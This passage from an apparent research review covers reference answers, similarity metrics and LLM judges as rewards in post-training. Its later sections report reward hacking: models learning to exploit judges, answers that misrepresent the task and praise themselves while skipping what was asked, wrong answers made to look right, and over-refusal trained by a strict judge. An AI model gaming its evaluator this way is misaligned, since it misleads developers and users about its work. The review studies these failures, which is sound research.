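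That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The percentages count ties as wins for BLEU. The second annotator preferred the reward model's answer in the remaining 47.5% of pairs, so if they called more than 5% of the pairs ties, they preferred the reward model's answer more often than BLEU's. With 120 pairs, each percentage also has a margin of error of about nine points. Both annotators were co-authors of the paper, although they had not helped set up the test. They agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.34 on pairs where both had a clear preference.

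### RefAlign and safety

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reference Answers*, use BERTScore in a similar method called RefAlign. For an answer $y$ of $|y|$ tokens and a reference $y^*$, the reward is

$$R(y, y^*) = \Big(1 + \frac{1}{C + |y|}\Big)\,R_{\text{BERT}}(y, y^*)$$

where $C$ is a constant. The model writes two answers to each instruction, and training makes the one with the higher reward more likely and the other less likely.

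The first factor is meant to discourage long answers, but its effect is small. With $C = 40$, the value used for general chat, it is 1.01 for an email of 60 tokens and 1.0025 for one of 360, so a BERTScore 1% higher is enough for the longer email to win. Recall already favours long answers, since extra text gives each reference token more chances of a match. In the chat experiments, the average length of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers grew from 1,977 to 2,433 characters.

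For safety, Zhao and colleagues used two references per prompt, one chosen for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. They calculated each answer's advantage separately for each reference and added the two advantages, giving harmlessness four times the weight. They trained Alpaca-7B this way and compared it with Beaver-v3.0, which had gone through three rounds of reinforcement learning with a reward model for helpfulness and a second model that scored harm. GPT-4o compared the two models' answers to 83 inappropriate questions.

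| References for RefAlign | Harmlessness: won, tied, lost | Helpfulness: won, tied, lost |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers from an existing dataset | 12, 9, 62 | 32, 14, 37 |
| Answers by Llama-3.3-70B | 40, 19, 24 | 41, 13, 29 |

RefAlign beat a much more complex procedure when it used Llama's references, but it lost three-quarters of the comparisons on harmlessness when it used the dataset's own references, which included some poor answers and wrong labels. A similarity reward can be only as good as its references because the formula doesn't measure their quality.

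The test is small, and other evidence is less favourable. Zhao and colleagues also scored answers to about 3,000 prompts with the kind of harm-scoring model that Beaver's developers had built. Beaver averaged −4.9 and RefAlign −4.2, where lower means less harmful, but a scoring model from Beaver's developers may favour Beaver. Some of RefAlign's safety came from copying Llama's tendency to refuse, which is harmless but often unhelpful. The procedure also used an LLM as a judge, because Llama-3.3-70B wrote two answers to each prompt and chose one as the helpful reference and the other as the harmless one.

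For general chat, RefAlign raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled AlpacaEval score from 26.0 to 38.9. SFT on the same references reached 32.5, and DPO with labels from a trained preference model reached 40.3. Without the length correction, RefAlign scored 47.0 and DPO 37.9, so much of RefAlign's lead on the uncorrected score seems to come from its longer answers.

### Overlap compared with a judge

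Shi and colleagues make the most direct comparison between these metrics and a judge. In further runs from the same SFT models, they use ROUGE or BERTScore instead of a judge to choose the DPO pairs.

| Source of the labels | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| ROUGE (average of ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2) | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
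| BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Reference-free self-judge | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Reference-guided self-judge | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |

At choosing between a model's own answers, the reference-guided judge beats both similarity metrics in every comparison, by 14 to 19 points on AlpacaEval and by 6 to 10 on Arena-Hard. The judge also beats them without a reference, although its lead over BERTScore for Llama on Arena-Hard is only 0.8 points.

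These results seem to conflict with Chang and colleagues', in which BLEU nearly matched a reward model. A likely explanation is that rewarding overlap has mostly the same effect as training a model to imitate the references. Chang and colleagues' Qwen models had not been through SFT, so they had much to gain from becoming more like the references, and longer SFT gave them the same benefit. Shi and colleagues' models had already trained on the references for two epochs. These models' five answers probably had much the same vocabulary and layout as DeepSeek-V3's, so the remaining differences in overlap were a poor measure of quality.

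This explanation fits AlpacaEval better than Arena-Hard, where ROUGE and BERTScore still added 8 to 11 points after SFT. Length may account for part of the difference. Unlike AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard does not correct for length, so if overlap labels made the answers longer, as they did in RefAlign, only the Arena-Hard scores would benefit. Shi and colleagues do not report the lengths of these models' answers.

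A judge can account for several things that overlap misses. It can treat "Sunday" as a serious error and "leaked" as a harmless change, based on what each word does in the message. It can detect that one added "not" reverses a sentence in which every other word matches. It can also use the instruction, which none of the three metrics do. If the tenant asked for an email of under 80 words, a judge can reject a longer one, however many phrases it shares with the reference. It may also accept a good offer that the reference lacks, such as leaving a key with a neighbour, for which overlap gives no credit.

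Overlap works best when good answers resemble one another, as they do most clearly in translation and also in short factual answers, provided the reference is short too. Overlap is also more useful early in training, when some of a model's answers ignore the instruction or are in the wrong language, and even a crude measure can rank them correctly. Chang and colleagues found that BLEU can score an answer up to 48 times faster than the 8-billion-parameter reward model. A judge that compares all ten pairs of five answers needs far more computation than either.

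The BLEU version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.7 on one benchmark's creative tasks, compared with 67.2 for the reward-model version and 60.4 after one epoch of SFT, even though creative writing should be the hardest case for overlap with a reference. The model started at 51.3, so it may have had a lot of basic writing to learn before finer choices of content began to matter.

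## Reference-guided scores and rubrics in online reinforcement learning

BLEU takes so little compute that it can score every answer a model writes during training. An LLM judge can also score these answers in GRPO, but it takes more compute. Shi and colleagues' judge compared 300,000 answers once, before DPO began. In online reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers at every step, and the judge has to rate them before the next update.

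GRPO's scores can come from a judge with or without a reference. *VerifyBench* (2025), a test set for reference-based scores, writes a reference-free reward as $r(x, y)$, a function of the instruction and the answer, and a reference-based reward as $r(x, y^*, y)$, which adds the reference. Either kind is useful only if it gives different scores to different answers. *QUEST* (2026) describes how to train agents that research a question and write a report. Its judge grades the agent's report and a reference report separately against the same criteria, and the reference anchors the scale. In a preliminary test without the reference, about half of the reports scored close to 1, so their scores barely differed.

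Online reinforcement learning also requires the judge to run at every training step. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on batches of 32 mathematics problems with eight answers to each, which requires 256 judgments per step and up to 256,000 over 1,000 steps. Their judge also generates written reasoning before it gives a score, which takes far longer than choosing a label.

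As the model changes, its answers may become unlike any in the judge's training data. Aggarwal and colleagues tested this by training a 32-billion-parameter judge separately on answers from each of three models, then using each version to train one of those models. That model averaged 43.4% on five mathematics competitions when the judge had been trained on its answers, 41.1% and 40.4% when the judge had been trained on other models' answers, and 41.9% when the judge was untrained. Every trained judge had improved on held-out answers from its own training source, but this improvement did not carry over to a different model's answers. The competitions have only about 30 problems each, so differences of one or two points could be noise.

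### Rating each answer against the reference

The simplest reference-guided reward is a single rating. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used it as a baseline in *Rubrics as Rewards*. GPT-4o-mini reads the instruction, the reference and one answer, then gives a score from 1 to 10, which the training program rescales to between 0 and 1. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 3,500 medical prompts from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with grading criteria written by doctors, and tested it on 1,000 others. The model scored 23.9% when the judge had no reference and 31.7% when it had one. SFT on the expert answers gave only 20.4%.

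Aggarwal and colleagues ran a similar comparison in mathematics, using problems whose answers are hard for a program to check. The table gives the model's average over the five competitions after training. Its average before training was 35.2%.

| Judge | No reference answers | With reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (a copy of the starting model) | 38.8% | 40.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.9% | 41.2% |
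| Qwen3-32B, trained as a judge | 43.4% | 43.2% |

References improved training with the small self-judge but made no clear difference with the large ones. This is surprising because references made the large judges much more accurate. The untrained 32-billion-parameter judge was right about 72% of the time without a reference and 88% with one. By the $2p-1$ rule, the reference should have made its training signal over 70% stronger.

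One explanation is that random errors slow learning in GRPO without changing where it ends, as Rad and colleagues found. Their analysis omits the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and Aggarwal and colleagues set that penalty very low. A judge that is right 72% of the time may be good enough for a model this small, given enough steps. In medicine, the expert answers probably supplied knowledge that GPT-4o-mini lacked, so it had more to gain from them.

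The accuracy gain from reference answers is well established for questions with a known answer. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that a 27-billion-parameter DeepSeek reward model exceeded 90% accuracy on such questions when its prompt included the correct answer.

### Turning the reference into a checklist

A judge that gives a single rating must decide which parts of a long reference matter, and it may decide differently for each answer. In the main method of Gunjal and colleagues, a language model reads the instruction and the reference in advance and writes a checklist, or rubric, of 7 to 20 items. It labels each item essential, important, optional or pitfall. During training, the judge works from the checklist and doesn't need the reference.

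There are two ways to turn the checklist into a reward. In the explicit version, the judge decides whether the answer satisfies each item, and the reward is the weighted share of satisfied items:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the answer satisfies item $j$ and 0 if it does not. The weights $w_j$ are 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole checklist and gives one score from 1 to 10.

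One example from Gunjal and colleagues asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer gives a total deficit of 780 units but recommends only about 150 at first, because rapid correction is dangerous. The checklist has two essential items (the formula and the safe dose), three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, with weights totaling 5.3. An answer that calculates 780 correctly but recommends giving all of it at once could still earn up to 2.7 points, or 51%. The implicit version has no fixed weights, so the judge can treat the dangerous dose as decisive. Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results with that version and describe fixed weights as potentially brittle.

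The HealthBench test compares checklists with the simpler rewards:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Direct rating, no reference | 23.9% |
| Rating against the reference | 31.7% |
| Checklist written without the reference | 32.0% |
| Checklist written from the reference | 35.9% |
| Checklist written by people | 34.8% |

A checklist written from the reference scored 4.2 points higher than a rating against the same reference, so how the judge receives the information matters. A checklist written without the reference did about as well as using the reference directly. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest checklist method significantly surpasses the reference rating, but the difference is 0.3 points.

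That difference is too small to draw a conclusion from. Elsewhere in the paper, a model trained with what appears to be the same kind of checklist, written by o3-mini with access to the references, scores 37.2% instead of 35.9%. If two such runs can differ by 1.3 points, the results cannot show whether people or models write better checklists either. They also cannot show whether the labels help, since removing them raised the score only from 37.2% to 38.8%.

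References seem to help partly by making up for the limits of the model that writes the checklist. Checklists by o3-mini gave 32.4% without references and 35.9% with them. Checklists by the better-performing GPT-4o gave 34.2% without references, which is about halfway between the two. Checklists also improved accuracy more for small judges than for large ones. Both results resemble Shi and colleagues' finding that references help weak judges most.

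HealthBench grades answers with checklists, so it may favour models trained on checklists. The implicit version improved on direct rating by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, but by at most 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Gunjal and colleagues describe the implicit version's advantage over rating against the reference as small.

A checklist can be more tolerant than a reference when a good answer takes a different form. If an item for the landlord email reads "makes it possible for a plumber to get in", an email that offers a key satisfies it as well as one that offers evening times. An item that reads "offers two evenings" would make the checklist as narrow as the reference. Checklists also inherit mistakes. One question in the science dataset is about how "immulcifiers" affect solubility, apparently meaning emulsifiers. The one-sentence reference answer is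 that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. The generated checklist has seven items, one of which requires an explanation of immulcifiers. Most of that checklist came from the faulty question and the model that wrote the items, and very little came from the reference.

### Using references to create new training data

Mehri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sample-Level Feedback*, also extract desirable characteristics from references, but use them to guide the writing of new training examples. They call these characteristics "reference-level feedback". The usual approach is to give feedback on each generated example, but there may be nothing better than the generating model's own work to compare it with.

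For instance, the landlord reference might yield the advice to state the facts briefly and propose a time. A language model could follow that advice when writing a new instruction about a broken lift and an answer to it. The reference then affects instructions that have no reference of their own, whereas a reference-guided judge needs a reference for every instruction it labels.

Mehri and colleagues produced 10,000 instruction–answer pairs this way and used them to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The best length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 43.96%. Shi and colleagues' Llama-3-8B reached 53.9% after supervised fine-tuning on 60,000 answers by DeepSeek-V3, but the two results can't be used to rank the methods because the starting models, data sources and amounts of data all differ. Mehri and colleagues' method needs no judge during training because the new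 pairs are used for supervised fine-tuning. It could be the first stage of a procedure like Shi and colleagues', but the new instructions would need their own reference answers before a reference-guided judge could label responses to them.

### Training a judge to recognise references

In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026), Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues train the judge alongside the model. The judge sees an instruction and one answer and estimates the probability that the answer is a reference and not the model's own work. That probability is the model's only reward. At each step:

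1. The model reasons about an instruction and writes a final answer.
2. The judge rates the final answer, without seeing the reasoning or the reference.
3. GRPO makes answers with higher ratings more likely.
4. The judge trains on the new answers and the matching references, with the correct author as the label.

The judge's prompt never includes the reference, so the judge has to store what it learns about references in its weights, as a reward model does.

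If the judge trains on equal numbers of references and model answers, its best possible estimate is

$$D(x,y) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the distribution of references and $\pi_\theta$ that of the model's answers. Suppose that 80% of reference emails offer a time for the plumber's visit and 20% of the model's emails do, and that nothing else differs. An email with a time earns a reward of 0.8 and one without earns 0.2. As the model offers times more often, the two rewards approach 0.5 and the judge can no longer tell the authors apart. Retraining the judge then shifts attention to whatever difference remains, much as SPIN does by replacing the rejected answers every round.

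One limit of the formula is that offering a key in the email earns nothing, because no reference does so, even if landlords would prefer it. The goal is to resemble the references, so an ideal judge would penalise any improvement on them that made the author recognisable.

Bou and colleagues tested the method on three tasks with exact answers, which let them compare it with a verifiable reward.

| Training | Four-digit multiplication | Arithmetic puzzles in code | Molecular formulas |
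|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable reward | 93.8% | 85.8% | 67.9% |
| SFT on references | 0.5% | 44.9% | 94.5% |
| Trained judge, smaller | 86.1% | 71.8% | 77.3% |
| Trained judge, larger | 94.9% | 87.8% | 81.6% |

With a large enough judge, the method matched the verifiable reward on two tasks and beat it on the third. SFT failed at multiplication because the references contain only the product, so the model learned to state a product without working it out. The trained judge rates only the final answer, so the model can reason before answering. For molecular formulas, though, plain SFT did far better than either kind of reinforcement learning.

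For an open-ended test, the researchers trained Qwen3-32B to write abstracts of medical grant proposals from their titles. Experts who saw a real and a generated abstract side by side mistook the real one for the generated one 55% of the time, compared with 44% before training and 50% expected from guessing. Each measured figure has a margin of error of about nine points, so the 11-point improvement is uncertain. The improvement was clear with five LLM judges, whose error rate rose from at most 4% to 35%. However, an abstract can pass for real without describing good research. The model was given only the title, so any preliminary findings it cited were invented, and the researchers describe the use of such findings as part of its improvement.

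The main convenience of a reference-guided judge is that it needs only a prompt. This method gives that up because developers have to train a second model throughout, often a larger one. The grant experiment used a judge with 235 billion parameters, and the 32-billion-parameter judge needed 4,000 steps to pass the verifiable reward on the coding puzzles. The team also had to skip some of the judge's updates to keep it from becoming too accurate too quickly. In the grant experiment, it mixed in old answers so that the judge did not forget earlier tricks. In effect, developers train a reward model on references instead of preference labels.

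The researchers justify this extra computation by arguing that a fixed judge is easier to exploit. In a separate experiment on paper abstracts, they used an untrained Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge and showed it a randomly chosen real abstract beside each generated one. By the end, 125 of 128 generated abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. This experiment does not test a judge like Shi and colleagues', which sees a reference answer to the same instruction as the outputs it compares.

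### Who the opponent is in pairwise and tournament rewards

Another way to avoid unreliable scores is to count how often the judge prefers an answer in pairwise comparisons. Several methods from 2026 do this during GRPO, and they differ in what they compare each new answer with.

*Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a baseline in which the judge compares the model's answer with a fixed, high-quality reference and decides which is better for the user. The prompt states that the model's answer may be better, so unlike RefMatch, this baseline does not reward similarity to the reference.

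A fixed opponent can't be much stronger or much weaker than the model. If each answer has a 5% chance of beating the reference, all eight answers in a group will lose with probability $0.95^8$, or about 66%. Their rewards are then equal, so the model learns nothing from the group. The same problem occurs once the model nearly always wins, because all eight answers will usually win.

Graded rewards avoid some of these ties. *Echo-N1* (2025), which trains a model for empathetic conversation, rewards each new answer with a reward model's estimate of the probability that it beats a reference. Reward hacking appeared after about 4,000 samples, compared with about 3,000 when the reward was the raw score. The reference's content may not explain the delay. Under the usual formula, the probability is $\sigma(r(x,y) - r(x,y^*))$, and $r(x,y^*)$ is the same for every answer to an instruction. The reference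 therefore only limits how much reward an answer can gain from an extreme score and cannot change the order of the answers.

Most of the new tournament methods do without reference outputs. The table assumes eight answers per instruction.

| Method | Opponents | Judge calls |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed opponent | one reference output | 8 |
| ArenaRL | the model's most probable answer, then the other samples | 14 |
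| Tournament-GRPO | the model's other samples | 7 per two-player knockout |
| RRC, all pairs | the model's other samples | 28 |
| MatrixReward | the model's other samples, on each criterion | 28 per criterion |

*ArenaRL* (2026) first ranks the samples by comparing them with an anchor, then runs a knockout tournament that pairs the strongest with the weakest, so that two good answers do not eliminate each other early. The model generates this anchor itself by greedy decoding, according to *ArenaFlow* (2026), which uses the same tournament, so the anchor is not a reference output. *RRC* (2026) has one version that compares all pairs and another that compares each sample only with a set of anchors, which *RankBuffer* (2026) describes as reference responses. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026)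 pairs the samples at random, judges each pair in both orders and drops any pair whose verdict changes with the order.

Comparing a model's own samples with each other almost always produces differences for GRPO to learn from. It does not measure absolute quality, since one of eight bad emails will still rank first. In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn that the average reward therefore cannot show whether training is working.

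Comparisons seem to train better models than separate scores. In *MatrixReward* (2026), Shen, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with many rewards, keeping the judge and the number of training steps the same. On four writing and chat benchmarks, the best method based on separate scores averaged 56.1. Tournament-GRPO averaged 57.8, ArenaRL 58.6, the all-pairs version of RRC 61.8 and their own method 63.0. The same judge provided the rewards and graded the benchmarks, so some of the gain may reflect that judge's preferences.

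The advantage of a tournament over plain pairwise comparison is less certain. Yang and colleagues report a gain of 4.5 points on a test of long research reports, but this compares the best of their ten tournament settings with a single baseline, exhaustive pairwise comparison, which scored 50.6. After the second pass through the data, the ten settings range from 46.0 to 55.1 and average 51.8, only 1.2 points above the baseline. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, simple all-pairs comparison scored 3.7 points higher than Tournament-GRPO.

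*RankBuffer* reduces the number of tokens the judge uses by keeping a ranked list of old answers to each instruction. The judge places each new answer on this list, then compares new answers with each other only when they fall in the same gap. *RankBuffer* came close to the performance of the all-pairs version of RRC while using less than half as many judge tokens.

Its experiments also compare outside answers with the model's own as opponents. One version starts the list with four ranked answers from a public dataset, and another starts with the model's own. When the list could change during training, the outside answers averaged 57.3 on four benchmarks, against 55.3 for the model's own. When the list stayed fixed after the first pass, the model's own answers did better, with 56.5 against 55.0. These results give no clear reason to prefer outside opponents. However, the outside answers serve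 only as points on a scale, and the judge is not instructed to check facts against them, whereas most of RefEval's benefit came from that instruction.

### What model developers document

Developers report using judges with reference answers in large-scale post-training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a reward model that checks whether a response matches the correct answer when a question has a free-form one. For questions without a correct answer, such as creative writing, the model receives only the question and the response. DeepSeek trained this model on preference data that includes the reasoning behind each reward, whereas Shi and colleagues use an untrained judge.

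The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) comes closer to their design. In the last stage of reinforcement learning, which covers more than 20 kinds of task, Alibaba's team prompts Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to score answers against a reference. The stage also uses rule-based rewards and a reward model that doesn't use references. Neither report measures the effect of using references.

*Olmo 3* extends reinforcement learning beyond mathematics and code to general chat. The 32-billion-parameter model's length-controlled AlpacaEval score rose from 69.1 to 78.6 with DPO, then fell to 74.2 after reinforcement learning and to 69.1 after a longer run. Its scores on mathematics and on following precise instructions improved during reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 1.5 points on AlpacaEval in the same stage. These results reflect the combined effect of all the rewards used in that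 stage, so they are not evidence for or against reference-guided judging.

The reports that do measure a reference's effect come from more specialised projects. *QUEST* reports the preliminary test in which scores bunched near 1 without the reference, but does not compare finished agents. It also reports that replacing a 4-billion-parameter judge with a 20-billion-parameter one left the order of three candidate reports unchanged on 28 of 45 tasks and never completely reversed it. *Echo-N1* measures when reward hacking begins. Aggarwal and colleagues at Meta compared finished models and found that references helped only with the smallest judge. That comparison covered mathematics, and their chat experiments used a judge without references. In the chat experiments, training Qwen3-1.7B on its own judgements of pairs of its answers raised its length-controlled AlpacaEval score from 37.5 to 43.9,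 compared with 43.0 when a leading Skywork reward model was the judge.

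## What happens when a model is optimised against the judge

Most of the results so far are either a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs or a trained model's score on a benchmark marked by another LLM judge. Training can make both misleading, because the model learns to write more of whatever the judge rewards, including answers it rewards by mistake. The answers in a fixed test set are chosen without regard to the judge's weaknesses. If an odd kind of answer makes up a thousandth of the test set, wrongly approving it hardly changes the judge's accuracy, but a model trained against that judge may end up writing little else.

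### Why a more accurate judge can be easier to exploit

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, saw this happen in mathematics, where the judge compares each answer with the known one. A program checked the answers first, and a small judge with 1.5 billion parameters reconsidered those the program rejected. After the researchers fine-tuned the judge for this task, the share of its acceptances that were right rose from 68% to 73% on a fixed test, and the share of right answers it accepted rose from 49% to 62%.

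The ranking of the two judges reversed when they were used in training. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 57.3 on six mathematics tests with the original judge and 55.6 with the fine-tuned one, barely above the 55.0 it reached with the program alone. The model had learned to write answers that the fine-tuned judge wrongly accepted.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, explain which mistakes a model will exploit. Training can reinforce a bad pattern only if the model already writes it sometimes and the judge accepts it. They call the expected number of such rewards per training step the pattern's exposure:

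$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times \text{FPR}$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers per step, $p$ is the share of those answers that follow the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate, the probability that it accepts such an answer. Suppose a model writes 256 answers per step. A pattern that appears in 1% of them and fools the judge 90% of the time is rewarded about 2.3 times per step. One that appears in 4% and fools the judge 60% of the time is rewarded about 6.1 times, so training should amplify it first.

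To test this, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO against seven judges, each of which compared answers with a reference. They tracked 14 patterns that contain no real mathematics, such as a lone symbol. In all 12 main runs where the model exploited the judge, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six of those runs. The judges' accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict whether the model would exploit them. On hard problems, the model exploited Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the less accurate original in only one.

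Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the untrained model followed any of these patterns, so Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned it to produce them. Without this fine-tuning, no exploitation appeared within 300 training steps. Exploitation also appeared only on hard problems, where most real attempts fail. On these problems, an empty answer that the judge accepts may earn the only reward in its group, which gives it a large advantage in GRPO.

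Whether the model can trigger an error therefore matters more than how often the judge errs. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect checkers, similarly concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to trigger make progress stall or collapse.

### Judges that reason and judges that do not

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in general chat in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their judges saw no reference outputs. Yixin Liu was also joint first author of Shi and colleagues' study.

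The researchers used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as a "gold-standard" judge, scoring answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores from about 164,000 examples. Some of these small judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first, and most of those that reasoned had also trained on the gold standard's written reasoning. The small judges then provided the rewards for up to 1,200 steps of GRPO, and the gold standard scored the trained models' answers to 1,000 new instructions.

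In the table, agreement is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 means a judge always gives the same score as the gold standard and 0 means agreement is at chance level.

| Small judge | Agreement with gold standard | Gold standard's scores for the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | rise, then collapse |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | rise, then collapse |
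| 8B, reasoning learned without the gold standard's examples | 86.0 | rise, then collapse |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the gold standard | 85.9 | high |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the gold standard | 89.3 | high |

The model learned to exploit the judge with the highest agreement, even though that judge had a rubric for each instruction, written by the gold standard. A developer who chose a judge by its agreement would therefore have chosen one that failed. Larger judges without reasoning delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, and neither did a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

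The high scores in the last two rows were also misleading. Liu and colleagues read 100 answers from a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found that they all used the same strategy. The answers misrepresented the task and claimed to be good without doing what the user had asked, and the gold standard gave them high scores. Scores had risen slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply, which suggests that the model found the strategy by trial and error. The researchers rewrote the gold standard's prompt several times to warn against such answers, without success.

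The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a newer version of the benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the model's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash 89.6% of the time. On the hard prompts, the model scored only 39.1%. Another Llama-3.1-8B model, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. OpenAI's o3, a leading model of 2025, scored 92.4% and 86.8%. The two Qwen models trained with the 4B judge scored much lower on the benchmark, so the result partly depends on the starting model.

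The small judges that had learned from the gold standard's reasoning probably copied its blind spots too, so a model that learned to fool them could also fool the gold standard. This would explain why the 8B judge that learned to reason without examples from the gold standard produced models that scored badly with it. Low scores from the gold standard exposed some models, but the researchers had to read the other models' answers to discover the deception in them.

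### Would a reference have helped?

A reference output should make this kind of deception harder. If the user asks for an essay and the reference is an essay, an answer without one is obviously different. A judge without a reference has less information for spotting false claims about what the task required. RefEval's rule against extra content should also lead the judge to penalise self-praise.

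*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) is the most direct test, though only on short factual questions. Yue and Vance used GRPO to train two models to answer a question or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" earned 0.5. At its normal setting, a reference-free judge accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, so the models learned to answer everything. They then made the judge stricter, so that it accepted only 35%.

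The stricter judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers about capitals of former states in Llama's training data, and Llama generalised from these few examples. On new questions, it refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had named correctly before training, including Rome for the Roman Empire. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama again gave almost all the right answers.

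The table shows results on PopQA, a set of factual questions. A model that gets every answer right scores 100, and one that always says "I don't know" scores 50.

| Source of the reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Known capitals refused (Qwen, Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answer key | 71.4 | 83.7 | 0%, 2% |
| Judge with the reference | 72.6 | 85.9 | 0%, 0% |
| Same judge, no reference, normal setting | 65.5 | 81.7 | 0%, 0% |
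| Same judge, no reference, strict setting | 66.9 | 69.0 | 82%, 98% |

Without a reference answer, the developer had to choose between a judge that accepted wrong answers and one that trained the model to withhold correct ones. Giving the judge a reference removed this trade-off, but a vote among five reference-free judges did not, because they were all uncertain about the same answers.

The mathematics experiments are the main evidence against relying on references. Those judges were given the correct answer and still accepted answers with no mathematics in them. Putting a reference in the prompt does not ensure that the judge uses it, as Lee and colleagues also found when they replaced true references with false ones.

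Weak judges seem particularly vulnerable. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models*, used GPT-4o to compare answers to factual questions with the target answer. They warn that less capable judges may accept very long wrong answers and so cause reward hacking, but give no figures.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect of a weak judge, using rubrics instead of references. At regular intervals, they measured what share of the rubric items that the training judge had newly begun to mark as satisfied were unanimously rejected by a panel of three stronger models. For medical answers, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with gpt-oss-120b. The judges' most common mistake was accepting an answer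 that met only part of a requirement. A judge that compares an answer with a long reference could easily make the same mistake.

The model may also learn the reference's style without its substance. Copying DeepSeek-V3's tone and layout is easier than getting every fact right, and Yue and Vance found that form carries over to new questions much better than facts do. When a grader rewarded long answers, the models wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs, but a grader's knowledge of the right answers corrected only about one answer per 100 new questions.

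Shi and colleagues' benchmarks test general instruction-following rather than recall of the training references, so individual facts in those references probably explain little of the improvement. More general habits, such as finishing a calculation or leaving out unrequested advice, could explain more of it, as could DeepSeek-V3's style.

None of these studies trains a chat model for hundreds of steps against a reference-guided judge and then checks whether the answers are really better. The obvious test would be to repeat Liu and colleagues' experiment with references in the judges' prompts.

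### How much pressure one round of DPO applies

Shi and colleagues' models had much less opportunity to find tricks than Liu and colleagues' did. DPO made about 940 updates, all using pairs chosen from a fixed set of 300,000 answers, so a trick that appeared in none of those answers could not earn a reward. In GRPO, a trick that earns a reward becomes more common in the next batch and can then earn more.

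As a rough estimate, if Shi and colleagues' models wrote empty answers as rarely as Lyu and colleagues' untrained mathematics model did, about 33 of their 300,000 answers would be empty. Even if the judge preferred every one, they would affect at most 33 of the 60,000 training pairs. A single round of DPO is therefore unlikely to have produced the kind of elaborate deception that appeared after hundreds of steps of GRPO.

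Common faults, by contrast, will often appear among five answers to one instruction, and *More Convincing, Not More Correct* shows that a little training can amplify them. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 school mathematics problems and judged them itself without a reference. DPO then trained it to prefer answers it had accepted over ones it had rejected, and the procedure was repeated once with new problems. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94% as the model learned to make wrong answers look right, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

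Choosing the pairs by exact match with the known answer instead did not inflate the judge's pass rate, and accuracy rose by about three points. This suggests that the reference-free judge, not DPO, caused the problem.

Having the judge write its own answer first also worked. When the prompt told the judge to recompute the answer, it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, but it accepted only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before making any comparison. That answer serves as a self-written reference, much like the one in Zheng and colleagues' arithmetic test. The method works here because the judge can solve 93% of these problems when it is free to reason.

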